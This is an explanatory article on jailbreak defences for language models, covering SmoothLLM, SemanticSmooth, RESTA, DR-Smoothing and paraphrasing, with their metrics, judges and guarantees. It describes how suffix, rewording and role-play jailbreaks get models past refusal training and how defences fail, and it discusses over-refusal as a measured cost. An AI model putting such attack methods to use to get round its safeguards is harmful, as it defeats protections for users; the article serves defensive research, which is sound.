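# Jailbreak defences that alter prompts or responses: how they work, what they cost and how they fail

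## Jailbreaks, defences and how both are measured

A large language model is a program that continues text, and a chatbot is such a program trained to answer its users. Developers also train it to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make the model give that help anyway. Jailbreaks and defences against them have both multiplied quickly. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to August 2026 and catalogued 116 distinct attacks and 63 distinct defences.

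Some of those defences retrain the model. Others are detection defences, in which a filter reads the prompt or the answer and decides whether to block it. Intervention defences change the prompt before the model reads it, change how the model generates the answer, or rewrite the answer afterwards. For example, SmoothLLM scrambles a few characters in several copies of the prompt, self-reminders add a line telling the model to behave responsibly, and SafeDecoding changes the probabilities of possible next words.

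### How a chat model writes, and why refusal can fail

A chat model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far: the operator's instructions, the user's message and whatever part of the answer already exists. A decoding rule picks one token, adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, which Jin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakZoo*, write as

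p(y | x₁…xₙ) = p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁…xₙ) × p(xₙ₊₂ | x₁…xₙ₊₁) × … × p(xₙ₊ₘ | x₁…xₙ₊ₘ₋₁)

where x₁…xₙ is the prompt and y is an answer of m tokens. Each factor depends on everything before it, so the opening words of an answer weigh heavily on the rest.

Refusal training changes these probabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known method, people score a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the scores, and training adjusts the chat model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If the scorers favour refusals of harmful requests, refusals become the likely continuation of such requests, but other answers remain possible. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, drew 100 answers to each harmful request without altering the request, and the attack success rate, as judged by a language model, was still 50%. They read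 this as a sign that safety training makes unsafe answers improbable without removing them.

A jailbreak raises that small probability, and researchers have offered several explanations of how. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) gathers evidence that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of an answer; refusals typically begin within the first 20. A prompt that carries the answer past its opening therefore reaches text on which the training had much less effect. A second explanation is that safety training, which teaches a model to break off, conflicts with pretraining, which teaches it to continue whatever text it is given. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) switched off individual attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, and measured how often jailbreaks succeeded. It found that some heads support refusal and others support continuation.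 A third explanation is that safety training includes few examples in rare languages or odd formats. These explanations are compatible, and different attacks probably exploit different ones.

Attacks also differ in whether they depend on exact characters or on meaning. A suffix attack appends a string, usually gibberish, to a harmful request. *SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) defines the attacker's problem as finding a suffix S for a goal G such that the model's response to the combined text [G; S] is objectionable. GCG, a search method from 2023, uses the model's gradients to find such suffixes, which depend on their exact characters. Meaning-level attacks use ordinary language to create a fictional setting, assume a role or claim authority, so a reworded version may work just as well. Some attacks, such as those that hide a request in a cipher or in program code, do not fit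 neatly into either group.

### Where a defence can act

Suppose a user asks a company's support chatbot to write a message that would trick people out of their passwords, and puts the request inside a story. A defence can first act when the prompt reaches the company's server, before it goes to the model. A detection filter might measure perplexity, which is how improbable the text is according to a language model. This catches gibberish suffixes but would probably let a fluent story through. An intervention would paraphrase the prompt, alter some of its characters or add a safety instruction. None of these defences requires access to the model's internals.

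The model then turns the text into activations, long lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. A detector can check these for patterns typical of jailbreaks. Activation steering alters the activations while the model runs, to push it towards refusal. After the last layer, the model produces probabilities for the next token, and a decoding defence can adjust these at each step to make refusals more likely and harmful continuations less likely.

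Finally, a defence can act on the finished answer. A classifier such as Llama Guard can block it, or a second model can revise it into something harmless. If the chatbot is also an agent that plans and uses tools, however, checking the answer cannot undo actions the agent has already taken. Mia and colleagues attacked the planning step of one such agent and judged 91% of its plans unsafe, although only 12% of its final answers counted as successful attacks.

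The boundaries between these groups are less settled than the walk-through suggests, and the published taxonomies place SmoothLLM differently. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, treat it as a detection guardrail that works on outputs. For Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, it is prompt modification, a branch of what they call mitigation as opposed to detection. Jin and colleagues file it under prompt perturbation, and Mia and colleagues under input filtering and transformation. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey common in computer security.)

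Each label is partly justified. SmoothLLM alters the prompt, then compares the resulting answers and takes a vote, which Robey and colleagues describe as a way to detect adversarial inputs. It is also an intervention, because the user receives an answer to an altered prompt. SafeDecoding is hard to classify for a different reason. It leaves the deployed model's weights unchanged but, as Jin and colleagues explain, it needs a second copy of the model with extra safety training to steer the choice of tokens. A reader who compares "detection" with "mitigation" across two surveys may therefore be comparing different sets of methods.

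### Counting successes and refusals

A test of a defence needs harmful requests and harmless ones. Mia and colleagues sort the outcomes into the four cells of a confusion table, in which "positive" means that the request was harmful. A harmful request that the system refuses or handles safely is a true positive (TP), and one that it helps with is a false negative (FN). A harmless request that it answers is a true negative (TN), and one that it refuses is a false positive (FP). The two basic rates follow:

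Attack success rate (ASR) = FN / (TP + FN)

Over-refusal rate = FP / (TN + FP)

Lower is better for both. Some papers call the second quantity the false refusal rate or, for filters, the false positive rate. Take 100 jailbreak prompts and 100 harmless requests, with invented results for three systems:

| System | Harmful, refused (TP) | Harmful, answered (FN) | Harmless, answered (TN) | Harmless, refused (FP) | ASR | Over-refusal | Correct overall |
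|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 60 | 40 | 96 | 4 | 40% | 4% | 78% |
| Moderate defence | 90 | 10 | 85 | 15 | 10% | 15% | 87.5% |
| Refuses everything | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The system in the bottom row has a perfect ASR because the formula contains only harmful requests, so a program that refused every message would score the same. Mia and colleagues saw this when they ran 16 defences on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts. Their configurations of two defences, Prompt Guard and Robust Aligned, refused every prompt, so both scored 0% ASR and 100% over-refusal. Both had an overall accuracy of 44.44%, the share of harmful prompts in the set (200 of 450).

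An ASR also means little without the undefended model's ASR on the same prompts. Hong and colleagues therefore report a defence gain, the ASR without the defence minus the ASR with it. The undefended rate also depends on the kind of prompt. In tests by Mia and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with no defence gave harmful help on 2.5% of XSTest's directly worded harmful prompts, but on 34% of a different set of harmful instructions, averaged over nine jailbreak methods. Testing a defence only on the direct prompts could have shown an improvement of at most 2.5 percentage points.

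A lower ASR does not always mean that a model is safer. Hong and colleagues found that Ministral-8B, a small open model, answered 55.2% of their harmful requests when asked directly, but only 24.8% on average across 16 attacks that rewrote the requests. In many cases, the model did not understand the rewritten request.

Utility is how well the defended model does ordinary work, and it has no single formula. For tasks with right answers, the usual measure is the change in accuracy:

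Change in utility = accuracy with the defence − accuracy without it

For open-ended answers, Mia and colleagues average three grades, for relevance, quality and helpfulness. Over-refusal cannot replace these measures, because a defence may garble a harmless question so that the model answers a different one. That response counts as answered in the confusion table but is useless to the person who asked.

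### Who decides what counts as success

Each answer has to be judged harmful or not, and when there are thousands of answers, the judge is rarely a person. The cheapest judge is a list of phrases. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), the keyword judge counts an answer as a successful jailbreak if it contains none of 30 refusal phrases, is at least 10 characters long and does not begin with an error message or a block by the provider. This rule is free, instant and repeatable, which mattered because the experiment produced about 215,000 answers.

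A keyword judge can misclassify responses because it checks only for refusal phrases and counts any response without one as harmful. Hong and colleagues describe an attack that hid a key word in a picture made of typed characters. The model misread the picture and gave harmless advice about supporting children. Their keyword judge scored this as a successful attack because the answer was not a refusal, while two model-based judges scored it as safe. In another of their cases, the model returned nothing, and the keyword judge again recorded harm. It also scored one harmful answer as safe because the answer happened to contain words from the refusal list.

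These mistakes can be larger than the effect being measured. For attacks in low-resource languages, which have little training text, Nguyen and colleagues obtained a mean ASR of 96.0% with keyword matching and 2.7% with a language-model judge. This is probably because keyword matching looks for English refusal phrases, so it counts refusals and muddled replies in other languages as successful attacks. Intervention defences are especially prone to this error because scrambling or rewording a prompt tends to produce confused replies, which a keyword judge may count as failures of the defence.

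A language-model judge assesses the content of an answer. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) gives GPT-4 both the harmful request and the answer, and uses it to judge whether the target model complied. An incoherent or evasive answer counts as a failed attack even if it contains no refusal. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) instead uses GPT-4 to grade answers from 1 to 10 and counts only a 10 as a jailbreak.

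Model judges are better suited to the question, but their scores depend on which judge is used and what it is given. Hong and colleagues scored 100 saved answers twice with the HarmBench classifier, which takes a description of the harmful behaviour alongside each answer. It marked 94% as harmful when the description was the attack prompt, and 10% when it was the original request. Another judge, which was given only the answers, marked 44%. The choice of judge can also determine whether a defence appears to work. For RPO, which adds an optimised safety text to the prompt, ASR rose by 3.2 percentage points under the answer-only judge, showed no clear change under the HarmBench classifier, and fell by 2.0 points under keyword matching. Hong and colleagues had no human labels to establish which result was right. ASR figures from papers that use different judges are therefore hard to compare,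 and a gap of a few points between them should carry little weight.

### Static and adaptive attacks, and four criteria for a defence

The attacker's knowledge affects the result as much as the judge does. A static attack is a fixed jailbreak prompt, made without regard to the defence under test. An adaptive attack is one that somebody has designed or optimised against that particular defence. There is a middle ground, since some general-purpose attacks query their target and revise the prompt in light of the replies. Hong and colleagues let such attacks search against the model and its defence together, which is harder on a defence than replaying old prompts, though still short of an attacker who has studied how it works. (The terms "static" and "dynamic" in the survey by Wang and colleagues describe defences, depending on whether they alter the input, and have nothing to do with this distinction.)

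Robey and colleagues built resistance to adaptive attacks into a list of four criteria for a good defence:

- Attack mitigation: the defence should reduce the success of the jailbreak in question, both in experiments and provably, and should withstand attackers who adapt to it.
- Non-conservatism: it should preserve the model's ability to produce realistic text. Changing every character of a prompt would stop any attack and leave the model with nonsense to answer.
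- Efficiency: it should avoid retraining and use as few extra queries to the model as possible.
- Compatibility: it should work across model architectures and types of data, and with closed models as well as open ones.

ASR measures the first of these if the tests include adaptive attacks, and over-refusal and utility together measure the second. Efficiency is measured in added seconds, tokens and model calls. Compatibility depends mostly on access to the model. A company that rents a model through an interface that only accepts prompts and returns text can reword prompts or check answers, but only the provider can steer activations or change token probabilities.

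## Perturbing the prompt and taking a vote

An adversarial suffix tends to stop working when a few of its characters change. Robey and colleagues showed this with suffixes that GCG had found for two open models, Vicuna (13 billion parameters) and Llama 2 (7 billion). The intact suffixes had an ASR of 98% on Vicuna and about 51% on Llama 2. When the researchers randomly altered 10% of each suffix, ASR could fall below 1%. (According to the paper's text, this happened with inserted characters and overwritten blocks, but according to the figure caption, it happened with scattered replacements.) SmoothLLM therefore alters every incoming prompt slightly, with the aim of breaking an attack while keeping the request readable.

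### The algorithm

SmoothLLM is a wrapper that sends prompts to a model and reads the answers. The defender sets three numbers: the number of copies N, the percentage of characters to change q, and the voting threshold γ. For each prompt, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Make N copies of the whole prompt and damage each one at random. An *insert* change picks q% of the characters and adds a random character after each. A *swap* change replaces q% of the characters, scattered through the text, with random ones. A *patch* change overwrites a single unbroken block whose length is q% of the prompt.
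2. Send every copy to the model and collect N answers.
3. Let a judge score each answer 1 if it counts as a jailbreak and 0 if it does not.
4. Average the scores. If the average exceeds γ, normally 1/2, the vote is 1; otherwise it is 0.
5. Return one answer, chosen at random from those whose score agrees with the vote.

The defence makes changes throughout the prompt because it cannot detect where a suffix starts, or whether there is one. If ten altered copies of an attack produce eight refusals and two harmful answers, the majority are refusals and the user receives one of them. If they produce six harmful answers and four refusals, the user receives a harmful answer.

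In the GCG experiments, the vote was really between refusing and answering, because the keyword judge gave a 1 to good answers to harmless questions as well as to jailbreaks. The system has to return those good answers, which is why it can return an answer that the judge has scored as a jailbreak.

On AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful requests, swap changes with more than six copies cut GCG's ASR below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. Even with two copies, swap changes at q = 10% reduced ASR from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2. Patch changes were less effective, reducing ASR to 39.8% on Vicuna and 11.0% on Llama 2. Suffixes found on Vicuna also worked on some closed models of the time, including GPT-3.5 (28.7%) and Google's PaLM-2 (24.9%), and SmoothLLM reduced these rates to below 1%.

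Some of these headline figures are best cases. For the main comparison across attacks and models, Robey and colleagues tried many combinations of N and q and plotted the one that worked best. They also ran a test with fixed settings (N = 10, q = 5%) on a different set of requests, where ASR for GCG on Vicuna fell from 58% to 1%. A perplexity filter, which needs no extra answers from the model, also reduced it to 1%. SmoothLLM did better than the filter against PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewording a request until another answers it, but 47% of those attacks still succeeded on Vicuna. In Robey and colleagues' own adaptive test, GCG did no better when they optimised it against a simplified stand-in for the defence. They claimed the state of the art in the 2024 preprint, but "improved robustness" in the abstract of the 2025 journal version.

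### Deriving the guarantee

SmoothLLM also gives a formula for the defence success probability, the chance that the defence stops a suffix attack. The derivation first calculates α, the chance that a single damaged copy fails to jailbreak the model, then uses it to calculate the chance that a vote among N such copies comes out safe.

Finding α requires an assumption about how attacks break. Robey and colleagues call a suffix *k-unstable* if the jailbreak fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters are changed, and succeeds whenever fewer are. This is a strong simplification because it assumes a sharp threshold where one would expect a gradual decline. The proof also assumes that damage to the request itself has no effect, although SmoothLLM scrambles that part too.

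Take a prompt of m characters, of which the last m_S form the suffix. Swap changes hit M characters, where M is q% of m, rounded down. Choosing M positions out of m is like drawing balls from an urn without putting them back, so the number i that land in the suffix follows the hypergeometric distribution:

Pr(i) = C(m_S, i) × C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A random replacement may happen to equal the original character, which has a chance of 1/v when the alphabet has v characters. The suffix therefore changes in at least k places with probability

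α = Σ Pr(i) × Σ C(i, ℓ) × ((v − 1)/v)^ℓ × (1/v)^(i − ℓ)

where the outer sum runs over i from k to the smaller of M and m_S, and the inner sum over ℓ from k to i.

The June 2024 revision of the paper prints this formula with C(M, i) in place of C(m_S, i), both in the main text and in the proof. That cannot be right, because the probabilities then don't always add up to 1. For a prompt of 10 characters with a 6-character suffix and 2 changes, the printed terms for i = 0, 1 and 2 are 6/45, 8/45 and 1/45, which add up to 1/3. The hypergeometric terms are 6/45, 24/45 and 15/45, which add up to 1. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) use the hypergeometric form in their own version of the proof in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*.

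In the corrected formula, α depends heavily on q. The attack prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, about 96 of them in the suffix, and the experiments used an alphabet of 100 characters. If a suffix of this length is 8-unstable, then at q = 5% all eight changes would have to land in the suffix, and α is about 0.01. Raising q to 10% allows sixteen changes and increases α to about 0.79.

The vote is simpler. Each copy is an independent trial that comes out safe with probability α, and the defence succeeds if at least half of the N copies are safe:

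Defence success probability = Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t), for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

| Chance α that one copy is safe | 1 copy | 2 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | 96% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 84% | 83% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 62% | 59% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 64% | 37% | 24% |

Voting amplifies whatever most copies do. If a copy is safe four times in five, ten copies give about 99% protection. If it is safe only two times in five, ten copies give about 37% and twenty give about 24%, so the extra copies make the defence worse. Robey and colleagues write that protection rises with N and q, but this is true of N only when α is above one half. The column for two copies looks inconsistent with the others because a tie counts as safe, so the attack succeeds only if both copies jailbreak the model. This probably explains much of the large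 gain the paper reports from a single extra query.

### When attacks do not break cleanly

The k-unstable assumption predicts that ASR falls to zero once enough characters change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested this on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna by counting successful attacks after different numbers of changes. ASR declined gradually and then levelled off above zero. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2 with swap changes, this curve fitted the results closely:

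ASR after k changes ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

On this curve, the attack success rate levels off at about 1.3% as more characters are changed. With patch changes, which alter a single block of characters, the rate fell more slowly and levelled off at about 4%. The proposed explanation is that a suffix depends on a few critical characters, which scattered changes are more likely to hit.

They therefore replace the sharp threshold with a probability. A suffix is *(k, ε)-unstable* if, once at least k of its characters have changed, the jailbreak succeeds with probability at most ε. The chance that one copy is safe then has a lower bound:

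α ≥ (1 − ε) × Pr(at least k changes land in the suffix)

Setting ε to zero recovers the original assumption. In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an organisation wants 95% protection against GCG on Llama 2 and accepts ε = 0.05. The fitted curve drops below 5% at six changes, so k = 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and q = 10%, the formula gives α of at least 0.93. They suggest ten copies, though by the formula two would already give over 99%.

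This guarantee is more believable, but it depends on measurements of known attacks. The curve must be measured again for each new attack, model or type of change. For example, the success rate of PAIR prompts fell more slowly than that of GCG suffixes and levelled off higher.

The 1.3% floor is an average over many prompts, so it doesn't show how much voting will help. If every suffix has a 1.3% chance of surviving in each copy, voting removes nearly all of the remaining risk. If instead 1.3% of suffixes survive in almost every copy, adding copies does not help against those suffixes. The fitted curve is consistent with both cases, and the binomial formula is safe to use only in the first. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) audits six defences that act on the prompt and separates those whose guarantee has a precise precondition from those that rest on experiments alone. SmoothLLM's guarantee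 requires k-instability, which an operator would have to check for each kind of attack.

### Answers to damaged questions

The defence also scrambles harmless prompts, so the user receives an answer to a damaged copy of what they wrote. In a prompt of 200 characters, q = 5% means ten wrong characters. Swaps can spread these over ten different words, while a patch usually damages two or three neighbouring words and leaves the rest intact.

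Patch changes reduced accuracy less than swap changes on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two choices per question. With patch changes at q = 5% and N = 20, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. With swap changes at the same settings, it fell to 64.3% and 66.1%. Using fewer copies lowered accuracy further. With two copies and swap changes, Llama 2 scored 55.1%, not much better than guessing. Swap changes stop more attacks but preserve less of the question, so the paper's best safety results and best quality results come from different settings.

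Robey and colleagues describe the losses on two other tests, OpenBookQA and ToxiGen, as particularly small, but scores on both had little room to fall. OpenBookQA has four choices per question, so guessing gives 25%. The undefended models scored 33% to 34%, and the defended ones scored 23% to 29% at q = 5%. ToxiGen asks whether a statement is toxic, so guessing gives 50%, and the undefended models were already close to that.

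A repair tested in the same paper raises γ to (N − 1)/N, so that with ten copies the vote is 1 only if all ten answers score as jailbreaks. If the vote is 0, the system answers the original prompt. On an instruction-following test, this restored accuracy to the undefended level at every q.

The stricter threshold helps because an attack now has to succeed in every copy. The chance of stopping it is 1 − (1 − α)^N, which always rises with N. Even at α = 0.4, ten copies give about 99%. The second half of the repair, as written, sends the intact prompt to the model when the vote is 0. The vote is 0 when the model refuses the damaged copies of an attack, so ASR should end up close to the undefended rate. Yet the paper reports an ASR of 0% for GCG on Vicuna with the repair, against 58% with no defence, so the experiment probably used a different rule from the one in the text.

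One rule that would fit the numbers is to return a refusal if the copies produced one, and to answer the original prompt only if the model answered the copies harmlessly. Protection would then depend entirely on the vote and on a judge that can distinguish a refusal from a harmless answer. The copies would only test the prompt, so an attack that passed the test would reach the model unaltered.

Heavy damage to the prompt also distorts the measurements. With four copies or fewer, q = 20% sometimes gave a higher ASR than a smaller q. Robey and colleagues traced this to confused replies from Llama 2, which often answered that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols. The keyword judge scored these replies as jailbreaks, and they also count towards a jailbreak in the vote, which uses the same kind of score. The researchers advise keeping q small enough for the prompt to keep its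 meaning, which limits how far a defender can raise q to satisfy the guarantee.

### SemanticSmooth: rewording the copies

To keep the copies readable, *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) replaces random character changes with seven transformations that should preserve the meaning: correcting spelling, putting verbs into the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarising, paraphrasing and reformatting. It keeps the vote. The model itself is instructed to make the changes, and each copy comes out differently because the model samples its words at random.

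Different transformations suit different prompts. Spelling correction rewrites much of a gibberish suffix but barely changes a fluent story. A summary may cut the fictional setting that a meaning-level attack depends on, but it may also drop details that a harmless user cared about. SemanticSmooth therefore trains a small network to choose transformations based on the prompt's text, rewarding it when the language model refuses attacks and answers harmless prompts correctly. The trained network mostly picked summaries and reformatting for attacks, and spelling and tense changes for harmless prompts.

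On Vicuna, which answered every attack prompt in the test when undefended, this version reduced the ASR to 2% for GCG, 20% for PAIR and 26% for AutoDAN, which evolves handwritten jailbreaks through many small edits. Vicuna's accuracy on instruction following fell from 46.8% to 44.2%, compared with 18.7% under SmoothLLM with swap changes. Llama 2's accuracy fell more, from 44.7% to 31.1%.

These results depend heavily on the network. When Ji and colleagues chose transformations at random, ASR for PAIR on Vicuna was 44% instead of 20%, and instruction-following accuracy was 30.7%. They had trained the network on GCG and PAIR prompts and on other questions from the same instruction-following test, so part of its advantage may come from having seen similar prompts. However, it also worked on AutoDAN, which was not in the training data. The test covered 50 harmful requests, so each one changes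 ASR by two percentage points. When PAIR could query the defended Vicuna directly, ASR rose to 34%.

Some GCG suffixes that look like gibberish seem to mean something to the model. When Vicuna paraphrased 100 GCG prompts, 83 of the suffixes became readable instructions, such as a demand for a certain format, tone or programming language. Human evaluators then saw one of the model's answers and two paraphrased prompts, and picked the prompt that matched the answer 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A paraphrase can preserve a suffix's meaning, which may help explain why 12% of GCG attacks on Vicuna still worked when paraphrasing was the only defence.

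SemanticSmooth has no guarantee of its own. The k-unstable assumption counts changed characters, and a paraphrase can change nearly all of them while leaving the attack's idea intact. The binomial vote calculation still applies if somebody measures α, as does the caveat about extra copies. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested a defence of this type, which summarises several copies and takes a vote, against encoded attacks on models that read both images and text. The attacks' combined ASR was 81% with five copies and 83% with ten. This difference is well within chance (p = 0.75), which suggests that adding copies cannot make up for a weak transformation.

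### RESTA: noise inside the model

A defence can also perturb the model's representation of the prompt instead of the text itself. Before a model processes a prompt, it converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that reflects how the token is used. RESTA, described in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025), makes ten copies of the prompt's embeddings and adds random noise to the part that came from the user, leaving the operator's instructions unchanged.

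RESTA also votes differently. Each noisy copy proposes the next token, the most common proposal wins, and all ten copies continue from that token. The voting stops after 20 tokens, which limits the extra computation, and the model finishes the answer from the clean prompt plus the opening chosen by vote. No judge is needed. The design relies on the tendency, described earlier, of models to keep refusing once they have started. Unlike SmoothLLM, RESTA needs access to the model's internals.

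The researchers compared several kinds of noise. One disturbs the embedding in every direction, while another only stretches or shrinks it, on the theory that its direction carries most of the meaning. With the second kind at a noise level of 0.8, ASR for GCG on Vicuna fell from 94% to 9%. SmoothLLM reached 7% in the same experiment but reduced answer quality much more. On AlpacaEval, where a grading model compares answers with those of a reference model, Vicuna won 61.5% of the time undefended, 57.7% with RESTA and 27.8% with SmoothLLM. RESTA did more harm to strict instruction following, where accuracy fell from 47% to 31.4%. Against PAIR, a noise level of 0.4 reduced ASR from 84.1% to 50% with almost no loss of quality, while a level of 1.0 reduced it to 30.4% but lowered the AlpacaEval win rate to 50.3%.

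To test whether the noise on embeddings made the difference, Hase and colleagues combined RESTA's voting with character changes instead. Against this hybrid, 44% of GCG attacks succeeded, and it scored lower on AlpacaEval than RESTA, so the embedding noise seems to matter.

The comparison favours RESTA in one respect. The best type and level of noise varied by attack, and the reported results use different settings for different attacks, but an operator has to choose one setting without knowing which attack will come. For a random-search attack on Llama 2, the chosen noise was of another type and far weaker, and ASR fell from 69% to 0%. The attack prompts were also fixed, taken from a public collection. Hase and colleagues call the results an initial proof of concept and offer no guarantee. RESTA protects only the first 20 tokens of the response, so if an attack survives them, the model generates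 the rest from the undamaged prompt, as with the repair to SmoothLLM.

### DR-Smoothing: damage, then rewrite

In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) combine the methods of SmoothLLM and SemanticSmooth. Their method, DR-Smoothing, first damages each copy of the prompt by changing characters or whole words, then rewrites it with one of SemanticSmooth's seven transformations. The damage is meant to break the attack, and the rewriting restores ordinary language, which the model handles more predictably. If the model answers more than half of the copies, the system answers the original prompt. Otherwise it returns one of the refusals. This rule avoids the problem in SmoothLLM's repair, where a majority vote to refuse could release the original attack.

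Lin and colleagues ran the three defences under the same conditions. In the table, "learned" means a trained network chose the transformations, and "random" means they were chosen at random. Accuracy refers to instruction following, and all figures are percentages.

| Defence | Vicuna: GCG ASR | Vicuna: PAIR ASR | Vicuna: accuracy | Qwen2.5: GCG ASR | Qwen2.5: PAIR ASR | Qwen2.5: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
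| None | 95.2 | 98 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 32 | 61.6 |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6 | 52 | 19.8 | 12.0 | 24 | 31.3 |
| SemanticSmooth, random | 7.4 | 42 | 25.2 | 7.4 | 26 | 42.5 |
| DR-Smoothing, random | 3.4 | 36 | 30.5 | 3.1 | 20 | 52.4 |
| SemanticSmooth, learned | 2.2 | 22 | 35.4 | 2.4 | 14 | 56.2 |
| DR-Smoothing, learned | 0 | 20 | 36.7 | 1.0 | 10 | 58.0 |

DR-Smoothing does best in every column when the transformations are chosen the same way, but how they are chosen seems to matter more than the added damage. For PAIR on Vicuna, moving from random to learned choice cuts SemanticSmooth's ASR by 20 points, while adding damage to the learned version cuts it by another two. The gap on Vicuna was wider against AutoDAN-Turbo, a later attack that builds up and combines jailbreak strategies, with an ASR of 38% for DR-Smoothing and 44% for SemanticSmooth. The study covered only 7-billion-parameter open models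 and GPT-3.5, so its results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

It is also unclear where the quality gain comes from. DR-Smoothing answers the original prompt after a favourable vote, whereas SemanticSmooth answers a reworded one, and that difference alone could explain the better accuracy. When Lin and colleagues tested the method without its rewriting stage, they reported only the effect on ASR, which rose from 0% to 7.2% for GCG on Vicuna. The full method with ten copies took 7.7 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.7 seconds for a single query.

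The word "guaranteed" in the title refers to a theorem about votes in general. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent trials can stray from its expected value. To stop an attack with probability at least 1 − ε, it is enough that

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N)

For ten copies and 95% protection, the bound requires an α of about 0.89. The exact binomial formula requires only about 0.70, so the bound is valid but not tight, as the paper describes it. More importantly, the bound doesn't establish whether α is ever that large for a real attack.

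Lin and colleagues assume that α grows at least in proportion to the amount of damage, q: α(q) ≥ α(0) + Lq. They call L a Lipschitz constant, but such a constant limits how quickly a function can change and does not guarantee a minimum rate. The inequality also cannot hold for every q, because α cannot exceed 1. The paper argues that rewriting raises L because it changes the prompt further, but rewriting could also restore what the damage removed. The prompts in the paper's examples stay changed, which is encouraging but does not establish a minimum rate. Like the threshold k that SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes, L has to be measured for the attack in question.

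### Hiding tokens instead of changing them

A guarantee can avoid such assumptions about the attack if the defence hides parts of the prompt. An attacker's token has no direct effect on a copy in which the model cannot see it. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, build on this. Their method keeps the operator's instructions visible, shows the model a random selection of the user's tokens in each copy, and takes a majority vote on whether the request is safe. If the user's text has n tokens, the model sees s of them, and an attacker has changed R, then the chance that a copy contains no changed token is

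P₀ = C(n − R, s) / C(n, s)

This holds for any attack that changes R tokens, whether the changes are gibberish or fluent prose. The certificate compares P₀ with the gap between the winning and losing shares of the vote. As printed, it requires a gap larger than 1 − 2P₀, which appears to be too weak. Suppose half of the copies contain a changed token, so P₀ = 0.5, and 60% of copies vote to refuse while 40% vote to answer. The gap of 0.2 passes the printed test because the threshold is 0. But the attacker may control every copy that contains a changed token. In every hundred copies, that could be 50 of the 60 that voted to refuse, leaving only 10 certain refusals. A worst-case argument needs a gap larger than 2 − 2P₀.

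Under that stricter condition, the certificate covers only small changes. Even when the vote is unanimous, P₀ must exceed one half. If the model sees ten tokens of a 100-token user prompt, the certificate covers at most six changed tokens. Showing the model more tokens makes the request easier to understand but reduces the number of changes covered. A meaning-level attack that rewrites the whole prompt changes far more tokens than any such certificate can cover.

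Few models can judge a request from a tenth of its words, so Cheng and colleagues fine-tune the model on prompts with hidden tokens. This loses the main convenience of SmoothLLM, which needs no training. On Llama 3, the method reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. Benign utility was 94.1%, compared with 74.3% for defences that change characters. These results were measured on particular attacks and do not depend on whether the certificate's condition is correct.

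## Rewording the prompt or adding safety text

Other defences change the prompt once instead of taking a vote over several copies. Some reword the user's text, while others keep it unchanged and add safety text around it.

With paraphrasing, retokenization and AlcaTRAz, the model answers the altered prompt. Backtranslation and SAID use the reworded prompt only as a test, so a harmless user still gets an answer to the original prompt.

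### Paraphrasing and retokenization

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, adapted paraphrasing from a defence used in image recognition. There, a generative model can encode and redraw an image to remove an attacker's small changes. For text, a second model paraphrases the prompt, and the chatbot answers the paraphrase. Ideally, the paraphrase keeps ordinary instructions intact but doesn't reproduce an adversarial suffix accurately enough for it to work. Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the paraphraser and limited its output to 100 tokens, or roughly 75 English words, which is enough for a short test request but not for a pasted contract.

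Paraphrasing fails when a task depends on exact wording. Suppose a user writes: *Correct the spelling in this sentence and change nothing else: "The comittee will definately recieve the parcle."* The paraphraser might produce: *Fix any spelling errors in the following sentence without altering anything else: "The committee will certainly get the package."* The chatbot then replies that the sentence contains no errors, because the paraphrase kept the meaning but removed the misspellings the user wanted corrected. The same could happen to someone who asks why a line of code fails or whether a line of verse scans.

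Jain and colleagues warned that paraphrasing can make answers worse and recommended combining it with a detector. Their perplexity filter flagged about one harmless prompt in ten, which is too many to block. If the system paraphrased the flagged prompts instead, those users would still get an answer, and unflagged prompts would reach the model unchanged. However, this would do little against fluent jailbreaks, because perplexity filters tend to miss them.

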